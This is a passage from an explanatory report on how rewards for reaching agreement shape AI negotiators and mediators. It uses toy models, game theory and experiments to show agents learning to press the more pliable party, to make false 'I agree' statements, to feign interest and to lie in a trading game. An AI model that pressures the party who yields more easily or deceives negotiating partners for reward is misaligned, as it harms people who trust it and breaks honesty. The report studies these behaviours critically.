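# Rewarding AI negotiators and mediators for reaching agreement

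## Negotiation, mediation and learning from reward

Negotiation is a discussion in which parties with different interests look for terms that all of them will accept. In mediation, a third party who belongs to neither side helps them look. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now do both, so far mostly in research settings. They haggle over prices and job offers, and they mediate simulated quarrels between neighbours or between workers and employers. Developers often train these models, or choose between them, using a score that depends on whether the parties reach a deal. A model could raise that score by pressuring whichever party gives way more easily, whatever the merits of that party's case.

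A negotiator works for one side, while a mediator works for neither. A buyer's agent that gets a lower price has done better, and nobody expects it to look after the seller. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2021) explains in its *Notes on Mediation* that a mediator helps the parties communicate but cannot impose a solution. The parties can usually stop whenever they like, and a mediation that ends without a settlement may still have corrected some unrealistic expectations.

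UNCITRAL also expects the mediator to have no financial or other interest in the outcome, but a few paragraphs later it accepts that the mediator's fee may depend on the outcome. These positions are hard to reconcile. The idea of paying mediators for settlements did not originate with machine learning.

### A sale in numbers

Suppose someone is selling a used bicycle, and a dealer has offered her $200 for it. She is negotiating with a buyer who can get an equivalent bicycle from a shop for $300. These are their outside options, meaning what each of them gets if they don't reach a deal.

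At a price of $240, the seller is $40 better off than with the dealer, and the buyer is $60 better off than at the shop. These gains are their surplus, which *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines as the value of the deal to a party minus the value of that party's outside option. Any price between $200 and $300 gives both sides a positive surplus. If the dealer had offered $320, no price would have done so, and the sensible result would have been a walk-away, or impasse, in which the negotiation ends without a deal. *PieArena*, a benchmark in which language models and business students negotiate exercises from MBA courses, used a case of this kind to screen models and kept only those that reliably walked away.

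When price is the only issue, every dollar one side gains is a dollar the other loses. Adding delivery to the deal can benefit both. The seller drives past the buyer's house anyway, so delivering costs her $5 of trouble, and it is worth $25 to him. If they move from $240 without delivery to $250 with it, her surplus rises from $40 to $45 and his from $60 to $75. A change that leaves at least one party better off and neither worse off is a Pareto improvement. Any deal between $200 and $300 is also a Pareto improvement on walking away, which is the reason to value agreement. People do not find all of these gains unaided. In one multi-issue exercise, 23 pairs of students captured on average 87% of the joint surplus available to them.

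A party's minimum acceptable offer, the least it will in fact accept, can differ from its outside option. The seller may remember what she paid for the bicycle and refuse anything under $260. The buyer, for whom the "minimum offer" is a maximum price, may have told his wife he would not go above $240. Both would gain from a deal at any price in the range, but as things stand they will not reach one. A party may also accept an offer worse than its outside option. A seller who is tired, or who has forgotten about the dealer, may take $190 and end up worse off than if she had gone home.

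Talk can change what the seller will accept, though it rarely changes what the dealer will pay. Suppose a mediator makes the same insistent case for compromise to the seller and the buyer. The seller lowers her minimum price from $260 to $235, and the buyer raises his maximum from $240 to $245. A deal is now possible, and she made $25 of the $30 in concessions. She is the pliable party, the one whose minimum acceptable offer falls more under the same pressure, and he is the firm party. These labels don't indicate who had the better claim.

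### How a model learns from a score

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts. It usually starts with a model that can already hold a conversation because it has learned to imitate human dialogues or follow instructions. The trainer gives the model private facts, such as the dealer's $200, and has it talk to a simulated partner, a second model that plays the other side. The partner is simulated because training can take a thousand conversations or more, and using people would be slow and expensive. When a conversation ends, a program calculates the score. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make its choices in that conversation more likely if the score was good and less likely if it was bad.

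"Good" here means better than usual. In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) weight the adjustment to every choice by *r* − *b*, where *r* is the score for the whole conversation and *b* is the average score so far. A choice can be a single word, but in their preferred system it is a move, such as "propose $50", which a separate component turns into a sentence.

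If a model selling the bicycle has been averaging 0.40, a conversation that scores 0.60 pushes up the probability of every choice in it, with a strength proportional to 0.20. A conversation that ends in a walk-away and scores zero pushes the probability of every choice in it down twice as hard, including any sensible refusals. The algorithm uses only the score, so agreements with the same score produce the same push, whether the partner agreed because the argument was sound or because they were worn down.

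Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed the same outline in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter language model to buy about 800 real products from a second copy of the same model, which played the seller. Each turn contained private reasoning, a message to the seller, and a formal move such as an offer or an acceptance. A program could read the final price from the formal moves without anyone interpreting the conversation. Their algorithm judges each attempt against others in the same group, which serves the same purpose as the running average.

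### Four ways agreement enters the score

What an agent learns therefore depends on how the score treats a deal. Researchers have included agreement in the score in four main ways. The table applies each to an agent selling the bicycle, and expresses the agent's surplus as a share of the $100 between the two outside options.

| Form of score | Deal at $205 | Deal at $240 | Walk-away | Whom it can train |
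|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat payment for any deal | 1 | 1 | 0 | Negotiators and mediators |
| Gate on the agent's own points | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 | Negotiators |
| Own points, with a penalty for no deal | 0.05 | 0.40 | −1 | Negotiators |
| Judge model's verdict | High if the judge finds the matter settled | The same | Low | Mediators, sometimes negotiators |

The flat payment is the simplest of the four and is an agreement reward in the strict sense, because it stays the same whatever the terms. A selling agent could collect all of it by accepting the first offer above zero, which is probably why it seems to be the rarest of the four in published work on negotiators.

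The gate, which is much more common, rewards an agent for the value of the deal to its own side and gives nothing if there is no deal. The best-known negotiation experiments use this rule, although they are easily misremembered as rewarding agreement itself. Facebook's *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) scored each agent on the points its own items were worth, with zero for no deal. Work with newer models on the same item-splitting game keeps that rule. In *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), an agent receives a reward of 1 for half of the attainable points, 2 for all of them, and 0 for no deal. *IB-RL* (2026) also rewards only the agent's own points, but its prompt tells the model to make sure that a deal is reached, so both the instruction and the score favour closing.

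How strongly a gate pushes towards agreement depends on what earns points. Liu and colleagues award points for surplus relative to a private limit. A buyer with a budget of $50, facing a seller whose costs are $30, scores 0.75 for a price of $35 and zero for a price of $50, the same as for walking away. If the seller's costs are $60, any deal would break the budget and score below zero, so the buyer does best by walking away. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) uses the equivalent reward for a seller, with points for surplus over cost, zero for no deal, and a penalty for selling below cost.

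A gate on raw value, however, can reward a deal that is worse than no deal. If the bicycle seller's agent is scored on the price it obtains, with zero for no deal, it earns 150 for selling at $150 and nothing for walking away, even though the dealer would pay $200. The item-splitting game doesn't have this problem because its outside option is worth zero points.

The penalty form goes further than the gate by giving agents a negative score when they fail to agree. He and colleagues used −1, and *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Concurrent Bilateral Negotiation* (2020) applies the same penalty to a buyer that bargains with several sellers at once. Penalizing failure in this way is equivalent to rewarding agreement. Adding 1 to every score in the table's third row gives 1.05, 1.40 and 0, which are the gate's scores plus a flat reward of 1 for any deal. The addition doesn't affect training,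 because the algorithm works with differences from the average, and those stay the same.

One of the human dialogues that He and colleagues collected shows how much reward an agent can gain by reaching agreement. A television was listed at $275, and the buyer's private target was $192. On the researchers' scale, a seller scores 1 at the listing price, 0 at the midpoint of $233.50, and −1 at the buyer's target. The two people settled on $225, which would give a selling agent about −0.2. That is a poor score, but far better than the −1 for walking away, which any price above $192 would beat.

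Scores based on an agent's own points don't suit a mediator, which has no points of its own. A penalty for failure would work, but it is equivalent to a flat reward for agreement. The remaining option is to have someone judge whether the mediation worked, and in practice the judge is another language model. This method came from work on negotiation. In *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used a model to judge whether the two sides had reached a deal, scored the answer 1 or −1 to decide whether the task was complete, and then had the model extract the price to measure the benefit to the agent's own side. The first step is about as close as published work on negotiators comes to a flat reward for agreement. In *ProMediConv*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted the design to train a mediator. Their judge chooses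 between "worsened", "remained the same", "improved" and "explicitly resolved", and has no price to extract.

A judge of this kind works from the conversation, so unless someone mentions the dealer's $200, it cannot know that settling at $190 left the seller worse off than not settling. The transcript may look like a success.

### Scores that only rank

Many systems are evaluated on agreement but never trained on it. *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) names success rate as the most widely used measure of whether an agent does its task. For mediators, *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a success rate alongside measures of consensus and of the risk that the dispute will go to court.

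A test score does not change the model itself, but it affects which system developers choose. A developer who tries twenty prompts and keeps the one with the most settlements has selected for whatever produced them. This favours the same kind of behaviour as rewarding settlements in training, but the effect is weaker because the developer can only pick among behaviours that some candidate already shows.

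Ranking negotiators by deal rate can also pick the wrong system. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates a negotiator's expected value by multiplying its chance of making a deal by the average value of the deals it makes. An agent that closes 95% of its negotiations at an average surplus of $30 is worth $28.50 per negotiation to its client. One that closes 80% at an average of $50 is worth $40, yet it ranks lower by deal rate. When Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models in simulated price negotiations, the strongest all had deal rates close to the ceiling but differed in how much surplus they obtained. The researchers separately counted deals that agents made when no price could have suited both sides, since agents should not reach a deal in those cases.

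### The question

Rewarding a model for reaching agreement might teach it to put more pressure on whoever yields more easily. A mediator trained this way would direct more of its pressure at whichever of the two people in the conversation lowers their minimum acceptable offer faster. A negotiator faces only one other party, so the nearest equivalent is learning to push harder against partners who yield than against partners who hold firm. Most of the training experiments involve negotiators, and most of those negotiators were trying to win points for themselves. A mediator has no points of its own to win, so results for one role do not carry over to the other without further argument.

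## Why a payment for any deal directs pressure at the party who yields

A small model, invented for this report, shows when an agreement reward would have this effect. A mediator earns 1 if two parties agree on how to divide 100, and 0 if they don't. It makes one proposal, and each party accepts if its share is at least its minimum acceptable offer. The mediator knows only that party A's minimum is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 80, and party B's anywhere from 10 to 40.

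Since the terms don't affect the mediator's pay, it should maximize the chance that A accepts times the chance that B accepts. If it offers *x* to A and the rest to B, with *x* between 60 and 80, then

chance of a deal = (*x* − 50)/30 × (90 − *x*)/30.

A higher *x* raises the first fraction and lowers the second. Their product, the chance of a deal, peaks at 0.44 when *x* = 70, where each party accepts with probability two-thirds.

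Now suppose the mediator can press one party before making its proposal, perhaps by repeatedly appealing for compromise or dwelling on the cost of going to court. A push lowers B's whole range by 10 but A's by only 2, because B is more pliable.

| What the mediator does | Best proposal (A/B) | Chance of a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Presses nobody | 70/30 | 0.44 |
| Presses B, whose range falls by 10 | 75/25 | 0.69 |
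| Presses A, whose range falls by 2 | 69/31 | 0.49 |
| Presses A, if A's range also fell by 10 | 65/35 | 0.69 |

Pressing B adds 0.25 to the chance of a deal, and pressing A adds only 0.05, because B moves further when pushed. The last row shows that if a push moved both parties by 10, the mediator would be indifferent between them, even though B starts out willing to accept far less. B's low minimum hurts B separately, because the mediator offers it only 30 before pressing anyone, and the pressure then adds to that loss.

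This result doesn't depend on the particular ranges. Let *F*<sub>A</sub> and *F*<sub>B</sub> be each party's chance of accepting a given share, and suppose pressure lowers A's minimum by *a* and B's by *b*. The chance of a deal is then *F*<sub>A</sub>(*x* + *a*) × *F*<sub>B</sub>(100 − *x* + *b*). If we write *y* for *x* + *a*, this becomes *F*<sub>A</sub>(*y*) × *F*<sub>B</sub>(100 + *a* + *b* − *y*), which for any given *y* depends only on the sum of *a* and *b*. Lowering either party's minimum by a point therefore helps the mediator equally, so it should press whoever gives up more points per push. The result holds if the two minimums are independent, pressure shifts a party's whole range, and the mediator can propose any split.

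When the mediator presses B, A's share rises from 70 to 75 although A has done nothing. If B's outside option is worth 28, the original proposal leaves B 2 better off than no deal, and the new one leaves B 3 worse off. The mediator earns 1 for either deal, whereas a reward based on what each party gets could differ between them.

A model could learn to press B during training without working any of this out. Suppose it presses A and B equally often at first and makes roughly the best proposal each time. Its average score is about 0.59. Conversations in which it presses B average 0.10 above that, and those in which it presses A average 0.10 below, so the training algorithm makes pressing B more likely.

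### When the pressure goes elsewhere

The mediator can target the more pliable party only if it knows which one is more likely to yield. If it can't tell, pressing A looks as promising as pressing B. But it may be able to find out by pressing both lightly and seeing who moves. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models make that inference and act on it.

Human mediators seem to decide whom to press partly from experience with a type of party. In *Civil Case Mediations*, Wall and Chan-Serafin (2009) observed 62 American cases mediated by 29 lawyers and judges. Plaintiffs conceded more than defendants. According to the researchers, the mediators had come to expect this and pressed plaintiffs harder, which encouraged further concessions. Jeri Kagel, a trial consultant who replied to the article, pointed out that plaintiffs can open as high as they like, while defendants in effect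 start from zero. A large concession from an inflated demand doesn't show that a plaintiff has lowered the minimum they would accept.

Wall and Chan-Serafin also did not detect any effect of the mediators' behaviour on whether cases settled. On rereading the transcripts, they judged that the mediator had made no difference in 27 of the 62 cases. However, *Friendly Persuasion in Civil Case Mediations* (Wall and Chan-Serafin, 2014) cites earlier work on labour disputes in which "pressing", which includes calling for concessions and lowering people's aspirations, was associated with more agreements. This conflict matters for the prediction because training on an agreement reward strengthens pressure only if pressure produces agreements, whereas a person may keep up a habit that achieves nothing.

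Pressing B, the pliable party, may also make B walk out, and the 0.69 shrinks accordingly. Once that risk passes about 29%, pressing A is the better choice, and past 36% pressing B is worse than pressing nobody. A party that knows its outside option and holds to it is safer still, because pressure can't lower its minimum any further.

Sometimes only the firm party's consent is in doubt. Suppose custom or law fixes the split at 60/40. B would certainly accept 40, so pressing B achieves nothing, while pressing A raises the chance of a deal from 0.33 to 0.40. A may also ignore appeals to compromise but take an independent valuation seriously. If the valuation lowered A's range by 12, the best proposal would be 64/36 and the chance of a deal would be 0.75, higher than the mediator could get by pressing B.

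A trade that both parties prefer can replace pressure, but not always. Suppose B can do A a favour that leaves B 2 worse off and A 12 better off. With the favour included, the best proposal is worth 75 to A and 35 to B, and its chance of success is 0.69. B is 10 better off than under pressure, but the mediator does equally well either way, so it has no reason to prefer the trade. If it has time for both, it can make a deal certain by finding the trade and then pressing B. Pressure would add nothing only if the trade had a net gain of 20 or more.

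The largest set of field data seems at first to be counter-evidence. *Mediation in Bargaining* (Larsen, Lu and Zhang, 2020) analysed 80,285 negotiations over used cars at American wholesale auction houses. When bidding fell short of the seller's reserve price, an employee phoned the seller and the highest bidder in turn to look for a price both would accept. The auction houses wanted as many sales as possible and assigned these mediators more or less at random. A mediator at the 75th percentile was 23% more likely to close a deal than one at the 25th, but differences between mediators had no statistically significant effect on price.

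Better deal-makers therefore did not systematically favour buyers or sellers. But the party more willing to yield is sometimes the buyer and sometimes the seller, so pressure on that party would raise prices in some negotiations and lower them in others, and these effects could cancel out in an average. The traders were also professionals who came back every week, and the better mediators did particularly well with sellers who brought the auction house a lot of business. A mediator who needs a trader's business next week has a reason for restraint that a payment per deal doesn't provide.

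### The gain from looking rigid

If the mediator puts more pressure on the party that responds to it, each party has a reason to hide how responsive it is. B would like to seem as hard to move as A, because the mediator would then have no reason to single B out.

B can also exaggerate its minimum. If B convinces the mediator that its minimum lies between 20 and 50 instead of between 10 and 40, the best proposal appears to be 65/35. B then gets 5 more whenever there is a deal, and the true chance of a deal falls only from 0.44 to 0.42. But if both parties raise their ranges by 10 and then refuse the offers they said they would refuse, the chance of a deal drops to 0.11.

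People already hide weaknesses from each other for the same reason. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, give the example of a buyer who urgently needs a web domain for a product launch. She hides the deadline while negotiating the price, because the seller could use it to hold out for more. If a mediator presses whoever seems most ready to settle, she has a reason to hide the deadline from the mediator too.

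### Why a mediator who only wants a deal is hard to believe

Mediators often press people by telling them about the other side. A warning that the other side won't move is a good reason to concede if it is true. In *Which Side Are You On?*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd (2003) asks when a party should believe such a warning.

In his model, one side holds something its rival wants and doesn't know how costly the rival would find a fight. The mediator has some fallible information about this and can pass it on. If the holder believes the rival is ready to fight, it makes a bigger offer, which makes conflict less likely whatever the mediator has learned. A mediator who cares only about avoiding conflict will therefore always describe the rival as ready to fight, and a holder who understands her motives will learn nothing from what she says.

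The values in Kydd's figures show how strong the mediator's temptation to lie is. The holder has 60% of the prize but would win a war only 40% of the time, and the mediator's information is right 60% of the time. Suppose this information suggests that the rival is reluctant to fight. If she reports it truthfully and the holder believes her, Kydd's formulas give an offer of 50% of the prize and a 20% chance of conflict. If she lies and the holder believes her, the offer rises to 58% and the chance of conflict falls to about 3%.

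Kydd concludes that the mediator must be partly on the side of the party she is advising, so that she dislikes needless concessions enough to admit when the rival is weak. With the same values, and assuming that conflict harms her as much as it harms the holder, she must care about the holder's share at least 78% as much as the holder does. Too much bias also destroys her credibility, because she would then play down a real threat.

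Kydd illustrates the argument with two wars. In 1982 the American Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's rulers that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain and General Galtieri didn't believe it. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade to meet Slobodan Milošević, and Russian sources say Moscow warned Milošević to take a NATO ground attack seriously. Russia was known to favour Serbia, and Milošević accepted NATO's terms. Two cases can't establish much. Kydd also cites an account of the 1999 case in which Russia had moved away from Milošević and the invasion threat wasn't important.

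A model trained on an agreement reward, if it behaves as the reward encourages, is in the position of Kydd's neutral mediator. A party who knew about the reward should discount the model's claims about the other side. But most disputants won't know how the model was trained, and false claims work on people who don't suspect them. A mediator in the used-car trade told Larsen and colleagues about a seller who would take $3,200. The mediator told the buyer that the seller wanted $3,600, waited for him to insist on $3,200, and then told each that the other had agreed. James Coben, a law professor and mediator, describes how a mediator may exaggerate progress early on to keep people talking, then exaggerate the danger of stalemate when a settlement is close. If only one party discounts such claims, the other is easier to sway.

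A mediator may also have reasons to be honest besides favoring one side. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, argue that mediators from democracies have more to lose from deception because their press is more likely to expose it. In *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, Kydd (2006) extends his question from warnings to building trust. He finds that in one-round interactions, a mediator interested only in promoting cooperation is also ineffective at building trust if she has no commitment to honesty. A payment per deal does not create that commitment.

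### What the mediator can learn from the parties

Kydd's mediator has her own information. In *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, Fey and Ramsay (2010) ask what happens if the mediator knows only what the parties tell her.

In their example, country 1 makes an offer to country 2, which can accept or go to war. War would cost country 2 either 0.1 or 0.5 of the prize, with equal probability, and only country 2 knows which. Country 1 can make a generous offer that country 2 will accept in either case, or keep 0.4 more for itself and face a 50% chance of war. Country 1's own war cost is 0.1, so it takes the gamble, which gives it more on average. An honest statement from country 2 would prevent the war, but a country with high costs would claim to have low ones to get the generous offer.

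A mediator doesn't solve this. If country 1 will believe what she passes on, country 2 has the same reason to lie to her as to country 1. Country 2 can safely tell her the truth only if country 1 won't believe her, and then the truth has no effect. Fey and Ramsay prove that in a broad class of bargaining games, the parties can reach the same outcomes through a mediator as by talking directly, whatever her preferences. The proof assumes that either side can refuse a settlement, that the mediator can't check what she hears or change the payoffs, and that the uncertainty is about each side's own costs of fighting.

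Fey and Ramsay's result is compatible with Kydd's, since Kydd shows which motives make a mediator credible once she has information, and Fey and Ramsay show that no motive makes her useful if she has none. Kydd notes in the same article that parties would bluff to a mediator as readily as to each other, and he sets aside where her information comes from. A chatbot that knows only what two people type is closer to Fey and Ramsay's mediator, while one with access to market prices or court records is closer to Kydd's.

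The case for neutrality also changes when a mediator has no information to pass on. *Bilateral Bargaining with a Biased Intermediary* (Yamaguchi, 2025) models a broker who suggests a price and earns a percentage of it. She has no private knowledge, so her credibility doesn't matter, and her bias only tempts her to suggest prices that are too high. In that model, an unbiased intermediary always does better than a biased one.

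Fey and Ramsay tested their theorem by reanalysing data on 688 international disputes between 1937 and 1984. Mediation by a go-between had no statistically significant association with a dispute ending, whereas arbitration and conciliation did. The estimates were 0.39 for mediation and 0.68 for arbitration and conciliation, with standard errors of 0.46 and 0.33, which is too imprecise to show that they differ. A study by Burcu Savun, which they summarize, provides stronger support. In it, the predicted chance of success was about 40% for well-informed mediators and 1% for those with no information of their own.

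Both models leave out the kind of pressure that worries people most, because their parties never tire, forget a better offer elsewhere, or accept less than they would get by fighting. The theorem allows for a chatbot to get more settlements than direct talks would, but it implies that any extra settlements must come from something other than relaying private information about what each side will bear. The chatbot might help people find trades, or it might wear someone down.

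### Mediators who sometimes give up

In later models, an uninformed mediator can do more, but she has to be willing to let some negotiations fail. In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) study disputes in which each side privately knows whether it is strong or weak. Strength affects who would win, so each side's private information matters to the other. They say this is why their conclusion differs from that of Fey and Ramsay, who model parties that are uncertain only about costs.

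Their mediator wants to make war as unlikely as possible. She hears from each side in private and must find a way to stop weak parties from claiming to be strong. She does this partly by sometimes abandoning the talks when both sides claim strength, which makes the claim risky. She also sometimes proposes an equal split between a strong party and a weak one. The strong party accepts because it can't tell whether its opponent is weak, and it would be worse off fighting another strong party.

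Suppose war destroys a fifth of the prize, a strong side beats a weak one 80% of the time, and each side is equally likely to be strong or weak. In the model's solution for these values, the mediator walks out in 57% of the cases where both sides claim strength. War then follows in 14% of all disputes, compared with 21% under the best honest direct talks. Hörner and colleagues warn that a mediator who can't commit to walking out may do no better than direct talks.

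The economist Jack Fanning reaches a similar result for bargaining in which some parties are inflexible and others only pretend to be. Many mediators ask each side privately whether it would accept certain terms and announce a deal only if both say yes. In *Mediation in Reputational Bargaining*, Fanning (2021) shows that this practice can help an uninformed mediator's clients only if she sometimes does not suggest a deal that both have accepted. In *Optimal Dynamic Mediation*, Fanning (2023) finds that the best mediator brings flexible parties together early and delays any agreement that involves an inflexible one. The delay reduces what a party gains by pretending to be inflexible.

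The same approach can discourage people from becoming stronger in order to bargain better. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2016) finds that direct peace talks settle more of the disputes that arise but increase the reward for arming beforehand, sometimes enough to cause more wars overall. When a mediator leaves weak parties little to gain by posing as strong, they also have less reason to arm.

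An agreement reward is compatible with a strategy of sometimes quitting, because over many disputes, minimizing the chance of war is the same goal as maximizing the chance of agreement. A trained model could also follow a fixed rule about quitting more steadily than a person could. But quitting makes agreement more likely only because people who expect it exaggerate less. If the simulated partners in training behave the same however often the mediator quits, every conversation it abandons scores 0, and it learns to keep pushing instead of learning the rule.

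## Negotiators trained on their own points: hard bargaining and feigned interest

Something similar happened in 2017, when Lewis and colleagues trained negotiators against a simulated partner. Each agent received its own points only if the two sides reached a deal. The agents learned to keep pushing, which worked in training but later led many human partners to walk out. Each agent faced one partner at a time, so it could not choose whom to press, as a seller with several buyers can. The experiment can still show which tactics such a reward favours, and Lewis and colleagues concluded that deception was one.

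### Dividing books, hats and balls

To collect human bargaining for their negotiators to imitate, the researchers paid people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls) by exchanging typed messages. Each person saw only what the items were worth to them, and the whole collection was worth 10 points to each side. A hat might be worth 5 points to one person and 2 to the other. Some items had value for both, so they couldn't both score 10. After ten turns they could give up, but then both got nothing. This produced 5,808 dialogues, about 80% of which ended in agreement.

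A small neural network learned from these dialogues to predict the next word, given one side's values and everything typed so far. It wrote fluent messages but compromised too easily. Lewis and colleagues then had two copies of the network negotiate with each other about 4,000 times, and updated only one of them. When they updated both, the language drifted away from human English.

The updates followed REINFORCE, a standard algorithm from 1992. As in the bicycle example, they depended on how far a score was from the average, but a word's position also mattered. Each of the agent's words received the weight

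γ<sup>*T* − *t*</sup> × (*r* − *μ*),

where *r* is the agent's score, *μ* the average score so far, *T* the length of the conversation in words, *t* the word's position in it, and γ is 0.95. Suppose an agent that averages 5 points scores 8. Its last word gets a weight of 3, while a word 20 places earlier gets about 1.1, so training concentrates on the end of the conversation, where the deal closes. After every four updates of this kind, the researchers added one update of ordinary imitation to keep the language human.

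They also tried planning, which changes how the agent picks a message without changing the network. Before each turn, the agent drafts ten messages, simulates the rest of the negotiation five times for each by predicting both sides' words, and sends the draft with the highest average score.

### Stronger against the imitator than against people

Lewis and colleagues tested four agents on new sets of items, against the imitator and people who mostly believed they were dealing with another person. The table lists the agent's average score first and its partner's second, with a failed negotiation counted as zero for both.

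| Agent | Score against the imitator | Deals | Score against people | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| With planning | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

The agent with both additions easily outscored the imitator and almost always reached a deal with it. It also outscored people, averaging 4.6 points to their 4.2. But the plain imitator had averaged 4.7 points when bargaining with people, who averaged 5.8. The extra toughness lowered people's scores by 1.6 points on average without raising the agent's.

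Reinforcement learning on its own lowered the agent's score with people from 4.7 to 4.3, although this was the score it had been training to raise. Adding it to the planning agent lowered that agent's score from 5.2 to 4.6. Lewis and colleagues read the results with people as a success for goal-directed methods over imitation, which is true of planning. The paper gives no margins of error, so the smaller gaps may be noise, but a fall in deals from 76.5% to 57.2% is hard to dismiss.

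When the strongest agent and a person did reach a deal, the agent scored 8.0 and the person 7.1, compared with 6.2 for the imitator and 7.6 for its partners. The combined total was higher, and 82% of the deals were Pareto optimal, up from 66%. People scored half a point less in these deals than in deals with the imitator, and most of the rest of their loss came from failed negotiations. This comparison may overstate the agent's performance, because the negotiations people gave up on were probably the harder ones.

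People gave up because the agent would not compromise. It often reworded the same demand each turn, and its conversations with people averaged 7.2 turns, compared with 5.3 for the imitator. In one conversation, the book was worth 6 points to the agent, the hat 4, and the balls nothing. The agent offered the balls and asked for the book and the hat. The person refused and asked for the book. The agent replied "Ok" but then restated its original demand, and the person eventually accepted, which gave the agent 10 points and the person 6. This repetition worked better on the imitator than on people, many of whom preferred zero points to giving in. Later researchers attributed the agent's behavior to an imitator that was too agreeable.

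That "Ok" was typical of the strongest agent, which often began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. Its human partners found this frustrating. Lewis and colleagues plausibly attribute the habit to the human dialogues used in training, where messages that began with "I agree" usually came at the end and the other person rarely bargained further. A network that has learned this pattern will predict that an offer is more likely to succeed if it starts with "I agree". That prediction may have been correct in training, because the imitator had learned from the same dialogues. An agent can therefore learn to make false statements just because they tend to precede agreement, without modelling what its partner believes.

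### The worthless books

The paper is better known for another tactic, feigned interest, in which an agent asks for something that has no value to it in order to concede it later. Lewis and colleagues write that their agents "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design".

Their example involves four books, two hats and a ball. Each hat was worth 5 points to the agent, and everything else was worth nothing. Each book was worth 1 point to the person, each hat 2, and the ball 2. The agent first offered the person only the ball, which would have left them with 2 points. The person refused, saying the ball would not give them anything. The agent then said it needed the hats and the person could have the rest. The person agreed, and the agent scored 10 points to the person's 6.

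This might work because the agent lost no points by dropping the books, yet doing so tripled the value of its offer to the person, from 2 points to 6. If the agent had begun by asking for only the hats, it would have lost 5 points with its next concession.

But the agent never claimed to value the books. It opened by demanding too much, which is ordinary haggling. The only false statement in the conversation was the person's, since the ball was worth 2 points to them. The outcome wasn't wasteful either, because 16 points is the highest total those items allow, though a person who knew that the agent cared only about hats might have held out for one.

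An agent that starts by asking for nearly everything will sometimes ask for items that are worth nothing to it and drop them later. If people in the original dialogues sometimes opened this way, an agent could also have picked it up by imitation. Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" of feigned interest but give no count. They also don't report whether the agents asked for worthless items more often than the imitator or the people did, or whether the agents scored higher when they did so. Without that evidence, the paper doesn't show that the agents learned feigned interest as a tactic.

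Even if the tactic is real, it may not come from training. The agent in the example used both reinforcement learning and planning, and the paper describes how planning could favour deception. The people in the dialogues were generally honest, so a network that imitates them rarely produces a deceptive message. But if one of the ten drafts is deceptive and scores well in the simulated continuations, the planner will send it.

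*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) measures deception on this task more directly, using "belief misalignment", roughly the gap between what a listener would come to believe and what is true. Instructing language models to deceive increased the gap in the item-splitting game, especially for smaller models. In conversations about housing, however, several models scored lower when told to deceive than when given no such instruction, and telling models to be truthful sometimes raised the score because they added many disclaimers.

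### A trading game with misleading moves built in

An earlier experiment, described in Efstathiou and Lemon's *Learning non-cooperative dialogue behaviours* (2014), does report counts. They trained an agent to play Taikun, a game they had designed in which two players swap wheat, rock and sheep one for one. The agent needed four wheat and five rocks, and its opponent needed four wheat and five sheep. The agent earned 1,000 points for a win and 500 for a draw, and lost 100 for a defeat. It earned nothing extra for misleading its opponent.

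At first the agent could only propose trades or do nothing, and it won 49.5% of 20,000 test games. The researchers then let it also say "I really need wheat", "I really need rock" or "I really need sheep". They programmed the opponent to treat these statements as true and hold back the resource the agent had named, which made the opponent more willing to trade the other two. The agent's win rate rose to 59.2%.

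Only the statement about sheep was a lie, and the agent used it 18 times. It said 87,123 times that it needed rock and 68,974 times that it needed wheat, and both statements were true. When it asked for rock, the opponent guarded its rock and handed over sheep, which it needed itself to win. The agent could then trade the sheep back for rock. Efstathiou and Lemon still class this as deception because they take "I really need rock" to imply not needing the other resources. The agent gained by hiding its need for wheat, but much of the damage came from the opponent's reaction to a true statement.

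In a shorter paper on the same game, *Learning non-cooperative behaviour for dialogue agents*, the agent lied routinely, most often by claiming that it needed wheat or sheep. Its win rate rose from 49.2% to 55.6%. The training differed from the other paper's only in details, such as a draw earning as much as a win. A reward for winning is the same whether the agent wins with a lie or a misleading truth, and small changes in training seem to have been enough to switch it from misleading truths to lies.

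The researchers also tried punishing manipulation. The opponent had a one-in-ten chance of noticing the first manipulative statement, and the chance grew with each further one. When detection only ended trading for the rest of the game, the agent kept manipulating and won 53.2% of its games. When detection meant losing the game, it switched almost entirely to the lie about sheep, which it told 19,435 times, and won only 36.1%. It would have won about half its games by never manipulating. Efstathiou and Lemon attributed this result to short training and expected a longer run to do better. A follow-up, *Learning to manage risks in non-cooperative dialogues*, found that what the agent learned depended on both the size of the penalty and the chance of being caught.

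The Taikun agent did not invent any of its misleading moves, and its opponent was designed to be gullible. The experiments show that an agent rewarded for winning will use deception if it is available and works. Deception is always available to a modern language model, because the model can write any sentence.

### A language model learns to haggle

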